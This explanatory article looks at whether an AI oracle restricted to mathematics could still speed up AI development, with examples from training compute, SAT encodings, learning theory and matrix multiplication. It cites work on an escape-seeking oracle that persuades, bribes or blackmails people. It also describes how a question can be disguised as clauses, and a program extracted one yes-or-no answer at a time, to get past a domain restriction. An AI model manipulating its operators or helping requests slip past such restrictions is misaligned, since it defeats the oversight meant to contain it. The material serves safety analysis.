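# Mathematical and algorithmic answers that accelerate AI capabilities

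## Background: an oracle limited to mathematics and computer science

An oracle, in the literature on AI safety, is an AI system that answers questions and takes no other action in the world. It sends no messages of its own, runs no programs on outside machines and controls no equipment. Somebody types a question, an answer comes back, and anything that happens afterwards happens because a person read the answer and acted on it. (Complexity theorists use the same word for an imaginary black box that solves any instance of a given problem in one step, which is a different idea.)

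The proposal dates from about 2005. In December of that year, Michael Wilson wrote on a mailing list that the oracle was the preferred option of Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford. Bostrom replied in *Re: Passive AI* (2005) that this might be too strong and that he had no settled opinion. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) reviewed the available ways of controlling such a system and concluded that even this narrow design is hard to make safe. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compared the oracle with two more active designs: the genie, which carries out one command and waits for the next, and the sovereign, which pursues long-range aims without waiting for commands. Part of the oracle's appeal is that it can work while confined. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, points out that a genie needs access to the world, and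 that operators who want to contain it tightly may do better to ask for blueprints instead.

A domain restriction further limits the oracle by allowing people to ask, or the system to answer, questions on certain subjects only. *From Superintelligence*, a reader's notes on Bostrom's book, uses mathematics as its example. The restriction limits how people use the system without reducing its abilities. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) uses "domain-specific oracle" for something weaker, a component that a larger system queries for one sort of task. Its example is the computer algebra system, a program that solves equations and works out integrals symbolically. The safety proposal concerns the stronger case of a very capable general system that its operators consult only on mathematics and computer science.

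### Why mathematics looks safe

The most obvious reason to limit an oracle to mathematics and computer science is the subject matter. A theorem about prime numbers contains no facts about people, pathogens or weapons, so an operator who asks only for such theorems won't learn how to culture a virus.

A system that has learned nothing about people should also be worse at fooling them. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes such a design, called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract science, engineering or mathematics problems and use transparency tools (methods for reading what happens inside a network) to make sure it isn't reasoning about anything else. This goes further than restricting which questions the system may be asked, since it also keeps information about people out of the training. Hubinger doubts that this is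 enough, because a model that reasons only about its own problems could still create other models that reason about more than that.

Many mathematical answers are hard to find but easy to verify. Finding the factors of a large number can take months of computing, while multiplying them back together takes an instant. Proofs can be checked by a program if they are written in a formal language such as Lean. The program goes through the argument line by line and rejects any step that does not follow. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) illustrates the practical value of this by comparing two imagined AIs. One produces 100 papers a day, of which 99 are correct, and a mathematician has to read all of them to find the bad one. The other produces ten papers a year, each with a formally verified proof, and that is the one a mathematician could use. Checking at scale is already happening. In September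 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had proved that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can become infinite after a finite time under a smooth outside force. Formalizing and checking the argument in Lean took 17 hours, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, though independent mathematicians had not finished reviewing the result when that paper was written.

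A checked proof establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but somebody still has to confirm that the statement means what the mathematician intended. Gusev and Bernal Neira count this as part of the human review. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers whether requiring every output to be a machine-readable proof might ensure that no valid output can do harm. It concludes that this probably won't work, because almost nothing people want from a powerful AI comes in a form they know how to verify, and because the verification itself may have flaws. The first objection is weaker for a mathematics oracle, since its users often do want proofs. But a proof checker tests whether an answer is true, which doesn't limit what people can do with it. If anything, they can use a verified result sooner.

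### The objection

Training an AI model consists of arithmetic, optimization and statistics, so a rule that permits mathematics also permits the theory of a dangerous technology, AI itself. An oracle that never discusses a virus or a person could still supply a better training method, a more precise theory of learning or a faster way to multiply matrices. Hubinger objected to STEM AI on these grounds, arguing that the technology it produces might make advanced AI much easier to build without making that AI any more likely to share human aims. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) makes the point about mathematicians in general, whose students become AI engineers and whose theorems become those engineers' tools. *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle*, a forum post, includes a faster AI chip, with a note that the reader may prefer not to use it because acceleration is bad.

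The objection is almost trivial if computer science is also permitted, since machine learning is a branch of it. An operator could exclude machine learning by name, but that helps less than one might expect. Mathematical language can express nearly anything, so a question that looks like pure mathematics can be about something else. *Provably safe systems* (2023) points out that standard set theory, the usual foundation for mathematics, can encode physics, engineering, computer science and economics.

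The restriction might also allow research that makes AI stronger while blocking research that makes it safer. Hubinger argues that STEM AI could not do alignment work, which aims to get AI systems to pursue what people want, because its safety depends on its never thinking about people. This argument seems somewhat overstated for a mathematics oracle. Levine lists open problems in logic, probability, algebra and analysis that bear on safety, and some of them don't mention people. For example, an oracle limited to mathematics could work on how long a proof must be before two programs that can read each other's code will cooperate.

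### What training consists of

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Given a passage of text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss measures how badly the model predicts. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. The negative logarithm is 0.69 for a token given probability 1/2 and 4.6 for one given probability 1/100. Training searches for weights that make the loss small.

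The search goes in small steps. For each weight, calculus gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight went up slightly, and the list of all these rates is the gradient. The optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient into a change of the weights. The simplest one is

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient.

A toy model with a single weight w illustrates gradient descent. The model predicts y as w times x, the only data point is x = 2, y = 6, the loss is the squared error, and w starts at 1. The prediction is 2, the loss is 16 and the gradient is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. With a step size of 0.05, w moves to 1.8 and the loss drops to 5.76. Further steps move w towards 3, where the loss is zero. Training a large model adjusts billions of weights at once in this way, and the choice of optimizer strongly affects how many steps it takes.

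Most of the computation in each step is matrix multiplication. Each layer stores its weights in a matrix, which is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplies it by another matrix containing the incoming data. To get the gradient, the computer then works backwards from the loss to the first layer, which requires about two more multiplications of the same size for every layer.

Developers measure this computation in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the schoolbook method takes about 2n³ FLOP, because the result has n² entries and each entry needs n multiplications and nearly as many additions. A common rule of thumb for a whole training run is six FLOP per weight per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Training a model with a billion weights on 20 billion tokens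 therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

### From FLOP to effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. Suppose a developer can afford 10²⁴ FLOP, and somebody finds a method that reaches any given loss with half the FLOP of the old one. The developer can pocket the saving and train the same model for 5 × 10²³. Or the developer can spend the full budget and get a model that would have cost 2 × 10²⁴ under the old method. The discovery acts like a doubled budget, though nobody has bought a single extra chip. Researchers express this as effective compute:

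effective compute = physical compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency over a fixed baseline.

Gains multiply, so a second halving, if independent of the first, raises the factor to 4, and doubling the number of chips as well raises it to 8.

Nobody knows precisely how fast AI methods are improving. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, which compounds to a factor of 27 to 216,000 over three years. Governments that hope to track AI development by monitoring large computing clusters have to keep lowering the threshold as methods improve, and at some point a dangerous training run fits on a cluster that nobody monitors.

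Algorithmic efficiency is usually not directly observable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the conventional approach, which defines capability as C = A × T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms, and estimates A by dividing measured capability by measured compute. Growth in capability that compute doesn't explain is counted as algorithmic progress, much as economists attribute to productivity the growth that labour and capital don't explain.

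This treats A as one number that applies at every scale. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found some support for this kind of simplification. In their data, algorithmic progress had a close to negligible effect on the exponents in scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict loss from model size, data and compute. A change in those exponents could have made each further increase in scale reduce loss by more than before.

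Ho's team had put the efficiency gain over about a decade at 22,000-fold, but Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found by experiment that most of the gain appears only in large runs. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny scale by current standards, they found that the gain could be as low as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold they attribute to better hardware over ten years. At 2023 compute levels, the move from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone accounts for 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

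*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also gives an extreme version of this pattern, in which C = min(A, T) × T. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, because there isn't enough compute to exploit the better algorithm. If reality is anything like this, a brilliant answer from an oracle is worth much more to a company with enormous clusters than to anybody else. But according to the same paper, the bias towards large scale may partly reflect what researchers looked for while their budgets were growing. An oracle asked about small budgets might find different methods. Similarly, the doubled budget in the example above holds only if the saving persists up to the larger scale.

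### True answers and deceptive ones

An oracle might lie, or might pick true statements that steer the reader. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) address this hazard in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assuming an oracle that has the goal of escaping and can win its release by using its answers to persuade, bribe or blackmail people. One of their remedies is an oracle that chooses each answer as if nobody would ever read it, which removes the motive to manipulate. Another is an oracle that can choose only from a short list of harmless replies. Restricting an oracle to questions about mathematics doesn't remove the hazard by itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk quoted in *Superintelligence 15*, argued that a system needs some goals even to decide how to think about a question.

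The objection from AI training doesn't depend on the oracle deceiving anyone. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) describes this kind of risk, which comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. In the case of the method that halves the FLOP, the oracle is honest, the method works, and the developer uses it as intended, to train a stronger model. Removing the oracle's motive to manipulate wouldn't help, since an oracle that answers as if nobody were reading would give the same method if it is the right answer. Limiting the oracle's output to a few bits might help, but only by withholding what the user asked for. The Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle is an extreme case of this limit. It reports only that a theorem has a proof in set theory, and Arbital's *Oracle* page could find no world-saving use for it.

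### Three claims that can come apart

A single method that an oracle could have supplied, and that saves compute in a real training run, is enough to show that answers in mathematics and computer science can speed up AI progress at least a little. The remaining question is how much compute the method saves at the scale where developers work, after accounting for the resources needed to implement it.

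The claim that the gains compound is much stronger. It requires a loop in which better AI gives better answers, which help build better AI, with each round's gains at least as large as the last. A single halving of training cost is enough to make the modest claim true, but it doesn't show that gains compound. Research might get harder faster than the researchers improve, or the loop might stall because developers lack the training compute to exploit better algorithms, as it would under the extreme formula above.

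The last claim is that abstract fields with no evident application are the most direct way to such gains. This could be false even if an oracle's answers are valuable and the gains do compound. If developers get most of their efficiency from writing code, running it on real chips and keeping what works, the system to worry about is one that does engineering, and confining an oracle to pure mathematics is safer than the objection suggests. Levine connects analysis and geometry to how models generalize and how their training proceeds, and algebra to the features they learn. These connections make the fields relevant to AI, but they don't show that a theorem in any of them would save more compute than a month of engineering.

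## How a pure mathematics question can ask for a piece of an AI system

A mathematics-only rule limits how people word their questions but not how they use the answers. Much of engineering, and nearly all of machine learning, consists of looking for an object that passes some test. If someone can state the test exactly, finding an object that passes it is a mathematics question, whatever the object is for.

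### A search problem with a checkable answer

Suppose a developer wants a spam filter and has m emails that people have labelled. The developer could ask an oracle for a program of at most s bits that labels all m emails correctly and takes at most T steps on each. To a computer, an email is a string of zeros and ones and its label is a single bit, so the developer can ask the same question without mentioning spam or anything else in the world: given m pairs of strings (x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ), find a string p of at most s bits such that a fixed universal machine, running p on xᵢ, outputs yᵢ within T steps for every i. (A universal machine is a mathematical model of a computer that can run any program.)

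The program itself is the witness, the object that shows an answer is right. Anyone can check it by running it on every example, which takes at most m × T steps. With 1,000 examples and a limit of a million steps each, that is a billion steps, or about a second on a laptop. Finding the program is much harder. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ strings of at most 100 bits (roughly a dozen characters of text), and a computer that tested a billion of them every second would need 80 trillion years to test them all.

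Complexity theorists study this gap between checking and finding, mostly through yes-or-no problems. P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a witness that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The problem "Is there a program of at most s bits that fits these examples within T steps?" belongs to NP, as long as s and T aren't enormous compared with the rest of the input. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question, which is still open, is whether NP contains anything more. If P = NP, then whenever a witness can be checked in polynomial time, one can also be found in polynomial time if it exists, though finding it may still take many more steps than checking it.

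*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys the research field devoted to problems about short programs. One standard problem in the field is to decide whether some circuit of at most a given size agrees with a list of input–output pairs. Another is to decide whether some program of at most s bits prints a given string within t steps. Both are pure mathematics, so an operator enforcing a domain restriction would have no obvious reason to reject them.

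An engineer usually wants a program that works on every input, which no list of examples can establish. The engineer can ask for a pair of strings, a program and a Lean proof that it meets a written specification within a stated number of operations. A proof checker then verifies the pair. The proof covers only what is in the specification, so an engineer who cares about the program's speed on a real chip also has to supply a mathematical model of the chip.

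### The same question as a list of clauses

An operator who reads every question might notice that this one refers to programs and examples, but someone could ask it without mentioning either.

The input to the satisfiability problem is a list of clauses, each of which joins true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. 3-SAT is the version with at most three variables per clause. It is NP-complete, so an algorithm can translate any problem in NP into it in polynomial time.

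For the spam filter the translation starts from the check. Running p on the m examples and comparing the outputs is a fixed calculation, so one can lay it out as a circuit of logic gates whose inputs are the unknown bits of p. Every gate's output then gets a variable of its own. Take an OR gate with inputs x and y and output z. Three clauses force z to have the right value:

(not x or z), (not y or z), (x or y or not z).

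If x is true, the first clause makes z true, and if y is true, the second clause does. If both x and y are false, the third clause makes z false. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) uses this construction, called the Tseitin encoding, to turn clauses of any length into short ones. AND and NOT gates can be encoded in much the same way. A final clause requires the circuit's last output, "every example fits", to be true.

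The result is a very long list of clauses about numbered variables. In any assignment that satisfies them all, the input variables encode a program that fits the examples. A reviewer can't tell from the list whether it came from a spam filter, a timetable or a puzzle.

### Why finding a short program amounts to learning

A program that fits the old emails is useful only if it also works on new ones. A long program can fit the old ones by storing all the answers, but a short program has no room for that. A theorem that Blumer and colleagues proved in 1987, often called Occam's razor, makes this point precise.

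Let H be the set of programs that the oracle may choose from. Call a program bad if it gets more than a fraction ε of new examples wrong. A bad program gets any one random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). H contains at most |H| bad programs. The probability that any of them fits all the examples is therefore at most |H| × e^(−εm). To keep this below a small number δ, it is enough to have

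m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

There are 2^1,000,000 programs of a million bits, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 693,147. With ε = δ = 0.01, the logarithm of 1/δ adds only 4.6, and dividing the sum by ε gives about 69.3 million examples. If the oracle returns a million-bit program that fits all of them, then with probability at least 99% the program is right on at least 99% of new examples. Raising the confidence by cutting δ to one in a billion adds only about 1,600 examples, but halving the error rate ε doubles the number needed.

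The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from the same source as the future ones, and that some program of the permitted size fits them all. Under these assumptions, any method of finding a program that fits is a method of learning. Goldberg and colleagues point out that the search problem is stated without reference to the source of the examples or the error rate. An oracle could therefore produce a spam filter without being given any information about the program's purpose.

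Somebody who asks for the shortest file from which a computer can reconstruct a given text, counting the decompression program as part of the file, is in effect asking for a good language model of that text. If a model assigns probability p to the next token, a compression program can use the model to store that token in about log₂(1/p) bits. The training loss is the same quantity with a natural logarithm, so an average loss of 2 per token corresponds to about 2.9 bits per token.

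In 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might be living in, depending on which problems turn out to be hard. In one, Algorithmica, P = NP or something close enough to it is true. Developers there would hardly need a theory of learning, because they could collect examples, ask for the shortest program that fits them, and use it. An oracle that could solve any search problem of this kind would put its users in Algorithmica, even if the rest of the world had no such method.

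### Asking for an agent

A post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, goes further and argues that a superintelligent mathematics oracle could easily help somebody construct a dangerous agent. In the post's example, somebody asks the oracle to find an object that is a utility maximizer, which is a system that chooses whichever action has the highest expected score on some fixed scale.

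A user can pose this as a search problem by writing a simulated world as a program, defining a score, and asking for a player of at most s bits that averages at least a given score from a list of starting positions. Running the simulation checks the answer. This is straightforward for a board game, but nobody has a simulation of the real world good enough that a program which does well in it would reliably do well outside it. The LessWrong argument seems right that the definition is easy to write, but most of the difficulty is in writing one that refers to the real world. A user would more plausibly get a good general planning method, which somebody could then connect to a model trained on real data.

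The same post proposes avoiding the simulation problem by asking the oracle for a better mathematics oracle. A program counts as better if it is more likely to answer a question from a specified distribution, with a valid proof, within a set time on an idealized computer. The author hoped that a successor designed for an idealized computer would have no reason to seize real ones, but conceded that this wasn't guaranteed. Whether or not it is safe, this is a request for a more capable AI, stated entirely in mathematical terms.

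### Rebuilding a solution from yes-or-no answers

Limiting the oracle to "yes" or "no" may not prevent all this, because a long series of answers can encode a whole program even though each one carries very little information.

Take four clauses on three variables:

(not a or b), (not a or not b), (a or c), (not c or b).

The user first asks whether the list is satisfiable, and the answer is yes. The user then asks whether it is still satisfiable with a set to true. The answer is no, because the first two clauses would then require b to be both true and false, so a must be false. Next the user asks whether b can be true when a is false, and the answer is yes. Finally, the user asks whether c can also be true, and the answer is yes. The user now has a complete solution from yes-or-no answers alone. Once the user knows that a solution exists, n more answers are enough to find one for n variables.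 Theorists call this a search-to-decision reduction. It works because setting one variable in a satisfiability problem leaves a smaller satisfiability problem.

The user needs a million answers for the million-bit program. The formula has many more variables, but the rest describe gates inside the check, and their values follow from the program's bits. A script asking one question per second would finish in under twelve days.

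A real oracle might answer "no" because it failed to find a solution, which could send the user down the wrong branch. The user can guard against this by asking about both values of each variable and acting only on a "yes", which at most doubles the number of questions. A checker inside the system can verify the witness behind every "yes" before releasing the bit. The extra questions require little more work from the oracle, since one full solution lets it answer "yes" to every question along that solution's branch. The method works even if each answer is limited to one bit, though a cap on the number of questions would block it.

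A yes-or-no oracle that only recognizes which strings have short programs doesn't automatically lead us to those programs. Nobody has shown that this recognition problem is NP-complete, so the method above may not apply. But Goldberg and colleagues describe many results that get from recognition to learning less directly. The one most relevant to a mathematics oracle starts from proofs that something is impossible.

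### Lower bounds that yield learning algorithms

A circuit lower bound is a proof that no circuit below a certain size computes a particular function. In 2016, Carmosino, Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Kolokolova showed how to convert some of these proofs into learning algorithms.

The conversion needs a natural property, a concept Razborov and Rudich introduced in the 1990s. A natural property is an efficient test that reads a function's truth table, the full list of its outputs, to separate simple functions from random ones. It must reject every function that small circuits of some type can compute and accept at least half of all functions. *The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove* (2026) explains that most lower-bound proofs don't appear to contain such a test because they rely on special features of a single function. Researchers can still extract one from many of these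 proofs, which they call naturalizing the proof.

Now suppose a small circuit of the right type computes an unknown function f, and the learner can ask for f's value on any input. The learner proceeds roughly as follows.

1. It uses f to build a generator, a procedure that stretches short random strings into long ones. The construction ensures that each long string is itself the truth table of a simple function.
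2. It applies the test. The test rejects the generator's strings and accepts at least half of truly random ones, so it can tell the two apart.
3. It applies a known reconstruction procedure, which turns any such ability to tell them apart, together with some values of f, into a circuit that agrees with f on most inputs.

That circuit is a learned model of f. Carmosino and colleagues applied the method to circuits with a fixed number of layers, built from AND, OR and NOT gates plus gates that count modulo a prime number. Theorists had proved lower bounds for these circuits in the 1980s, and three decades later the proofs led to an algorithm that learns them in only slightly more than polynomial time. The algorithm must be able to choose its own inputs, and its guarantee covers uniformly random inputs. Both conditions are very different from training on text that people wrote.

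Nobody seems to have turned any of the lower bounds that AI systems proved in 2026 into a learner. In November Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. This means that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, which has the same formula as the determinant of a matrix except that every sign is a plus. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, both proofs end in diagonalization, an old technique that constructs something different from every candidate on a list, and this should let them avoid the limits on natural proofs. If so, they probably contain no natural property to convert into a learner. A day later, according to Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, OpenAI proved lower bounds on matrix multiplication and on the Fourier transform. These also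 concern arithmetic on numbers, whereas the 2016 method starts from a test on true-or-false functions.

The lower bounds that would matter most for AI concern threshold circuits. Each gate takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs 1 if the sum is large enough, much like a neuron in a simple neural network. In October 2026, Goldberg and colleagues still described strong lower bounds for threshold circuits with just two layers as a frontier of the field. The method also has a limit, because a learner that handled every circuit of polynomial size would break standard cryptography. If that cryptography is secure, no such learner exists.

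### Finite compute and P versus NP

The case for treating mathematics as dangerous has so far relied on an oracle that can solve any search problem. A real solver runs on finite hardware, and most theorists think that P ≠ NP, in which case no fast method solves all problems in NP. When OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, the theorist Lance Fortnow noted in *Open No More* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that none of the results brought P versus NP any closer to an answer. By late November, Aaronson felt that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off, and he was 96% confident that the statement is true.

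A proof that P ≠ NP might be less useful to operators than they hope, because it would mean only that every polynomial-time method fails on some inputs. A method could still work on the input that a particular developer cares about. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) points out that good software often solves practical cases of NP-complete problems, including satisfiability and route planning. Machine learning is perhaps the best example, since finding network weights that fit a set of data is hard in the worst case, yet developers do it every day with gradient descent.

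But that success also weakens the argument. If developers can already search for programs that fit their data, an oracle speeds them up only when its method uses less compute or finds a better program. An oracle that answered the spam question by running gradient descent on its own computers would be doing the developer's training run with about the same amount of compute. If the oracle does have a better method, it makes more sense to ask for the method, which also works on other people's data.

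### The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a more precise guess about hardness than P ≠ NP. Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999 that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. Hundreds of results about the difficulty of other problems assumed it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced on October 26, 2026, that the hypothesis is false. Anthropic released its own disproof soon after.

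A disproof of this hypothesis is an algorithm, so here a question from pure theory had a program as its answer. The program counts the satisfying assignments of a formula in about

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps, where O hides a constant factor. The fraction multiplying n, log log n / √log n, shrinks towards zero as n grows, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. It shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and a hidden constant of 1, it is about 0.97 for a million variables and still 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ variables. Earlier algorithms for 3-SAT already manage about 0.39.

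The actual constants are much worse. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that the better of its two algorithms tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store such a formula. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved Anthropic's version and calculated when it would overtake the best existing methods. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, the crossover fell from about 2^33,858 clauses to about 2^420, or roughly 10^126, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, the estimate after the improvements is still 2 to the power of 8.6 billion. Tuning the constants won't fix this, since Majdoddin also proved that no algorithm in a broad family containing Anthropic's can beat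 the best existing methods on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables. Theorists use the term "galactic algorithm" for a method that is faster only on inputs too large ever to occur.

Many problems gain nothing from the new algorithm, even on galactic inputs. Its running time depends on the number of variables after translation into 3-SAT, and translation usually adds variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives this as the reason the result doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) finds a similar obstacle for problems whose solution must be a connected part of a network, because the natural encoding needs about n log n variables. With n log n in place of n in the formula above, the exponent grows faster than n, so trying all 2ⁿ subsets is quicker.

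The same thing happens with the search for a program that fits examples. A million-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps on each of 69 million examples gives a formula with at least 69 billion variables, even if each step adds only one. The fraction in the exponent would have to be below 1/69,000 for the algorithm to be faster than trying every program, which is already infeasible. So the disproof gives a developer no new way to train a model.

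The theory has also changed less than one might expect. Brunner and colleagues show that many of the old hardness results survive in slightly weaker form under a hypothesis from 1990. That hypothesis implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99, and the new algorithm is consistent with this. But the episode does undermine confidence in expert opinion about which problems are hard. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the disproof, then raised it to 96% after the November results.

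### How to spot a dataset

Learning from examples also requires the user to send the examples. If each of the 69.3 million examples takes 1,000 bits, the question is almost nine gigabytes long. Translating it into clauses hides its meaning but makes it even longer. An operator who doesn't understand the question can still see that it isn't a conjecture about prime numbers, and can reject it for its size.

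This is a fairly good defence against someone who wants the oracle to train a model on data from the world. It works less well when a short description can replace the data. The rules of chess fit on a page, and a program that follows them can generate as many games as anyone wants. It doesn't work at all against questions about methods, which need no examples. A request for a way to multiply two n-by-n matrices with fewer multiplications fits on one line, and the answer could make training cheaper.

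## Faster matrix multiplication, from the exponent to the chip

A faster way to multiply matrices can mean different things to different people. A theorist wants to know how the number of operations grows as the matrices become very large. A developer of numerical software wants a formula that multiplies small matrices, say four by four, with fewer multiplications. An engineer wants the standard calculation to run faster on a particular chip. AI systems have recently produced new answers to all three questions, and the least mathematical answers have been the most useful. The engineering answer cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%, while the answer to the theorist's question, a theorem that settled a problem theorists had worked on since 1969, saves no compute.

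### From eight products to seven

One can multiply two large matrices by cutting each into four square blocks and treating the blocks like numbers. Each of the four blocks of the result is a sum of two block products, which makes eight products in all. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to compute the result with seven.

Take the top right block of the result, which is A₁₁B₁₂ + A₁₂B₂₂. (A₁₁ is the top left block of the first matrix, B₁₂ the top right block of the second, and so on.) Strassen gets it by adding two different products:

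A₁₁(B₁₂ − B₂₂) + (A₁₁ + A₁₂)B₂₂.

The two terms in A₁₁B₂₂ cancel. Computing this block still takes two products, but both are used again in other blocks. Five of Strassen's seven products go into two blocks each.

Each of the seven products is a product of smaller matrices, so the same trick works on it too. Doubling n multiplies the number of multiplications by 7 instead of 8, so the total grows as n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.81, instead of n³. The example in the rest of this section is n = 16,384, which is 2¹⁴ and about the width of a layer in a very large language model. At that size, Strassen's method would need about 6.5 times fewer multiplications than the schoolbook method if the splitting continued down to single numbers.

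The matrix multiplication exponent, ω, describes how the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows with n. It is the smallest power of n that methods can get arbitrarily close to. It can't be below 2, because the result has n² entries. Many theorists expected it to be 2, though they had little evidence. Chris Umans of Caltech told Quanta Magazine (2021) that he wanted it to be 2 "because it's beautiful".

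Progress towards an exponent of 2 was slow. Most of the later records came from the laser method, which builds large products out of one small identity that Coppersmith and Winograd found. François Le Gall, quoted in Quanta Magazine (2024), described the numerical gains since 1987 as small and extremely difficult to obtain. By 2025 the best bound was 2.371339. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues used an AI system to lower it to 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026). For n = 16,384, a change of that size in the exponent reduces the operation count by less than 0.2%, ignoring constant factors.

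### The proof that ω is at most 9/4

OpenAI then lowered the bound twice for matrices of complex numbers. A preprint dated September 24, 2026 brought it below 2.258, and one dated October 2 brought it to 9/4, or 2.25. Mathematicians quickly worked through the argument and simplified it. In *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) extended the bound to every field, meaning every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. They also showed that no combination of the proof's ingredients can give a bound below 9/4. In *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) gave a shorter proof of the 9/4 bound.

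OpenAI's proof establishes the exponent without constructing the algorithms. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm. It starts from the fact that interpolation can multiply a polynomial that has *a* coefficients by one that has *b* with only *a* + *b* − 1 multiplications. To multiply a polynomial *A* by each of *c* + 1 others, *P*₁ to *P*₍c₊₁₎, the method goes as follows.

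1. Combine neighbours into c new polynomials, E₁ = P₁ − zP₂, E₂ = P₂ − zP₃ and so on, where z is the variable.
2. Multiply each of them by A.
3. Shift the second result by one place, the third by two places and so on, and add everything up. Nearly all the terms cancel. What remains is AP₁ at the low end and −zᶜAP₍c₊₁₎ at the high end.
4. Read off AP₁, use it to get AP₂ from the first result, use that to get AP₃ from the second, and continue.

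This gives c + 1 products for c multiplications, but each new polynomial has one more coefficient than the old ones, which cancels the gain. The real saving comes from the middle of the sum in step 3. If c is large enough, there is a run of zeros between the two ends, which can hold part of another product, A times some polynomial Q. Pass spreads the coefficients of Q over the E's and multiplies them by a symbol ε to keep them separate from everything else. Interpolation removes ε at the end, and c multiplications now give c + 2 results.

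Repeating the trick in many variables multiplies the gain. Pass then combines versions in which the two inputs and the output swap places, and gets an identity of Strassen's kind: it multiplies two grids of blocks with fewer block products than usual, and one applies it again to every block product. For a given c, the method can get arbitrarily close to the exponent

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

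In the formula, 2/c is the gain in results and 3/(c − 1) is the growth in the length of the polynomials. With c = 10 the formula gives 2.367, which beats every record set before September 2026. With c = 100 it gives 2.261. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, and the whole expression approaches 9/4.

### The matching lower bound

On November 24 OpenAI proved that no method can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4. This surprised Aaronson more than the upper bound had. He had doubted that ω was 2, but he had not expected proving it was larger to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

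Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, outlines the argument, a proof by contradiction. If some algorithm had an exponent below 9/4 by a fixed margin, one could use it to repeatedly compress networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. A separate theorem gives a lower bound on the size of these networks. Repeated compression would shrink them below that bound, so the algorithm can't exist.

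OpenAI's Lean proof covers the statement that ω = 9/4 over every field. It defines an algorithm as a list of additions, subtractions and multiplications, counts each as one step, and requires the output to equal the matrix product exactly. It leaves out division, but this makes little difference because Strassen showed in 1973 that over infinite fields, eliminating divisions doesn't change the exponent. It also leaves out the manuscript's more precise bound, that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n ≥ 2. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that an independent rebuild of the 257,771 lines of Lean passed two separate checking programs.

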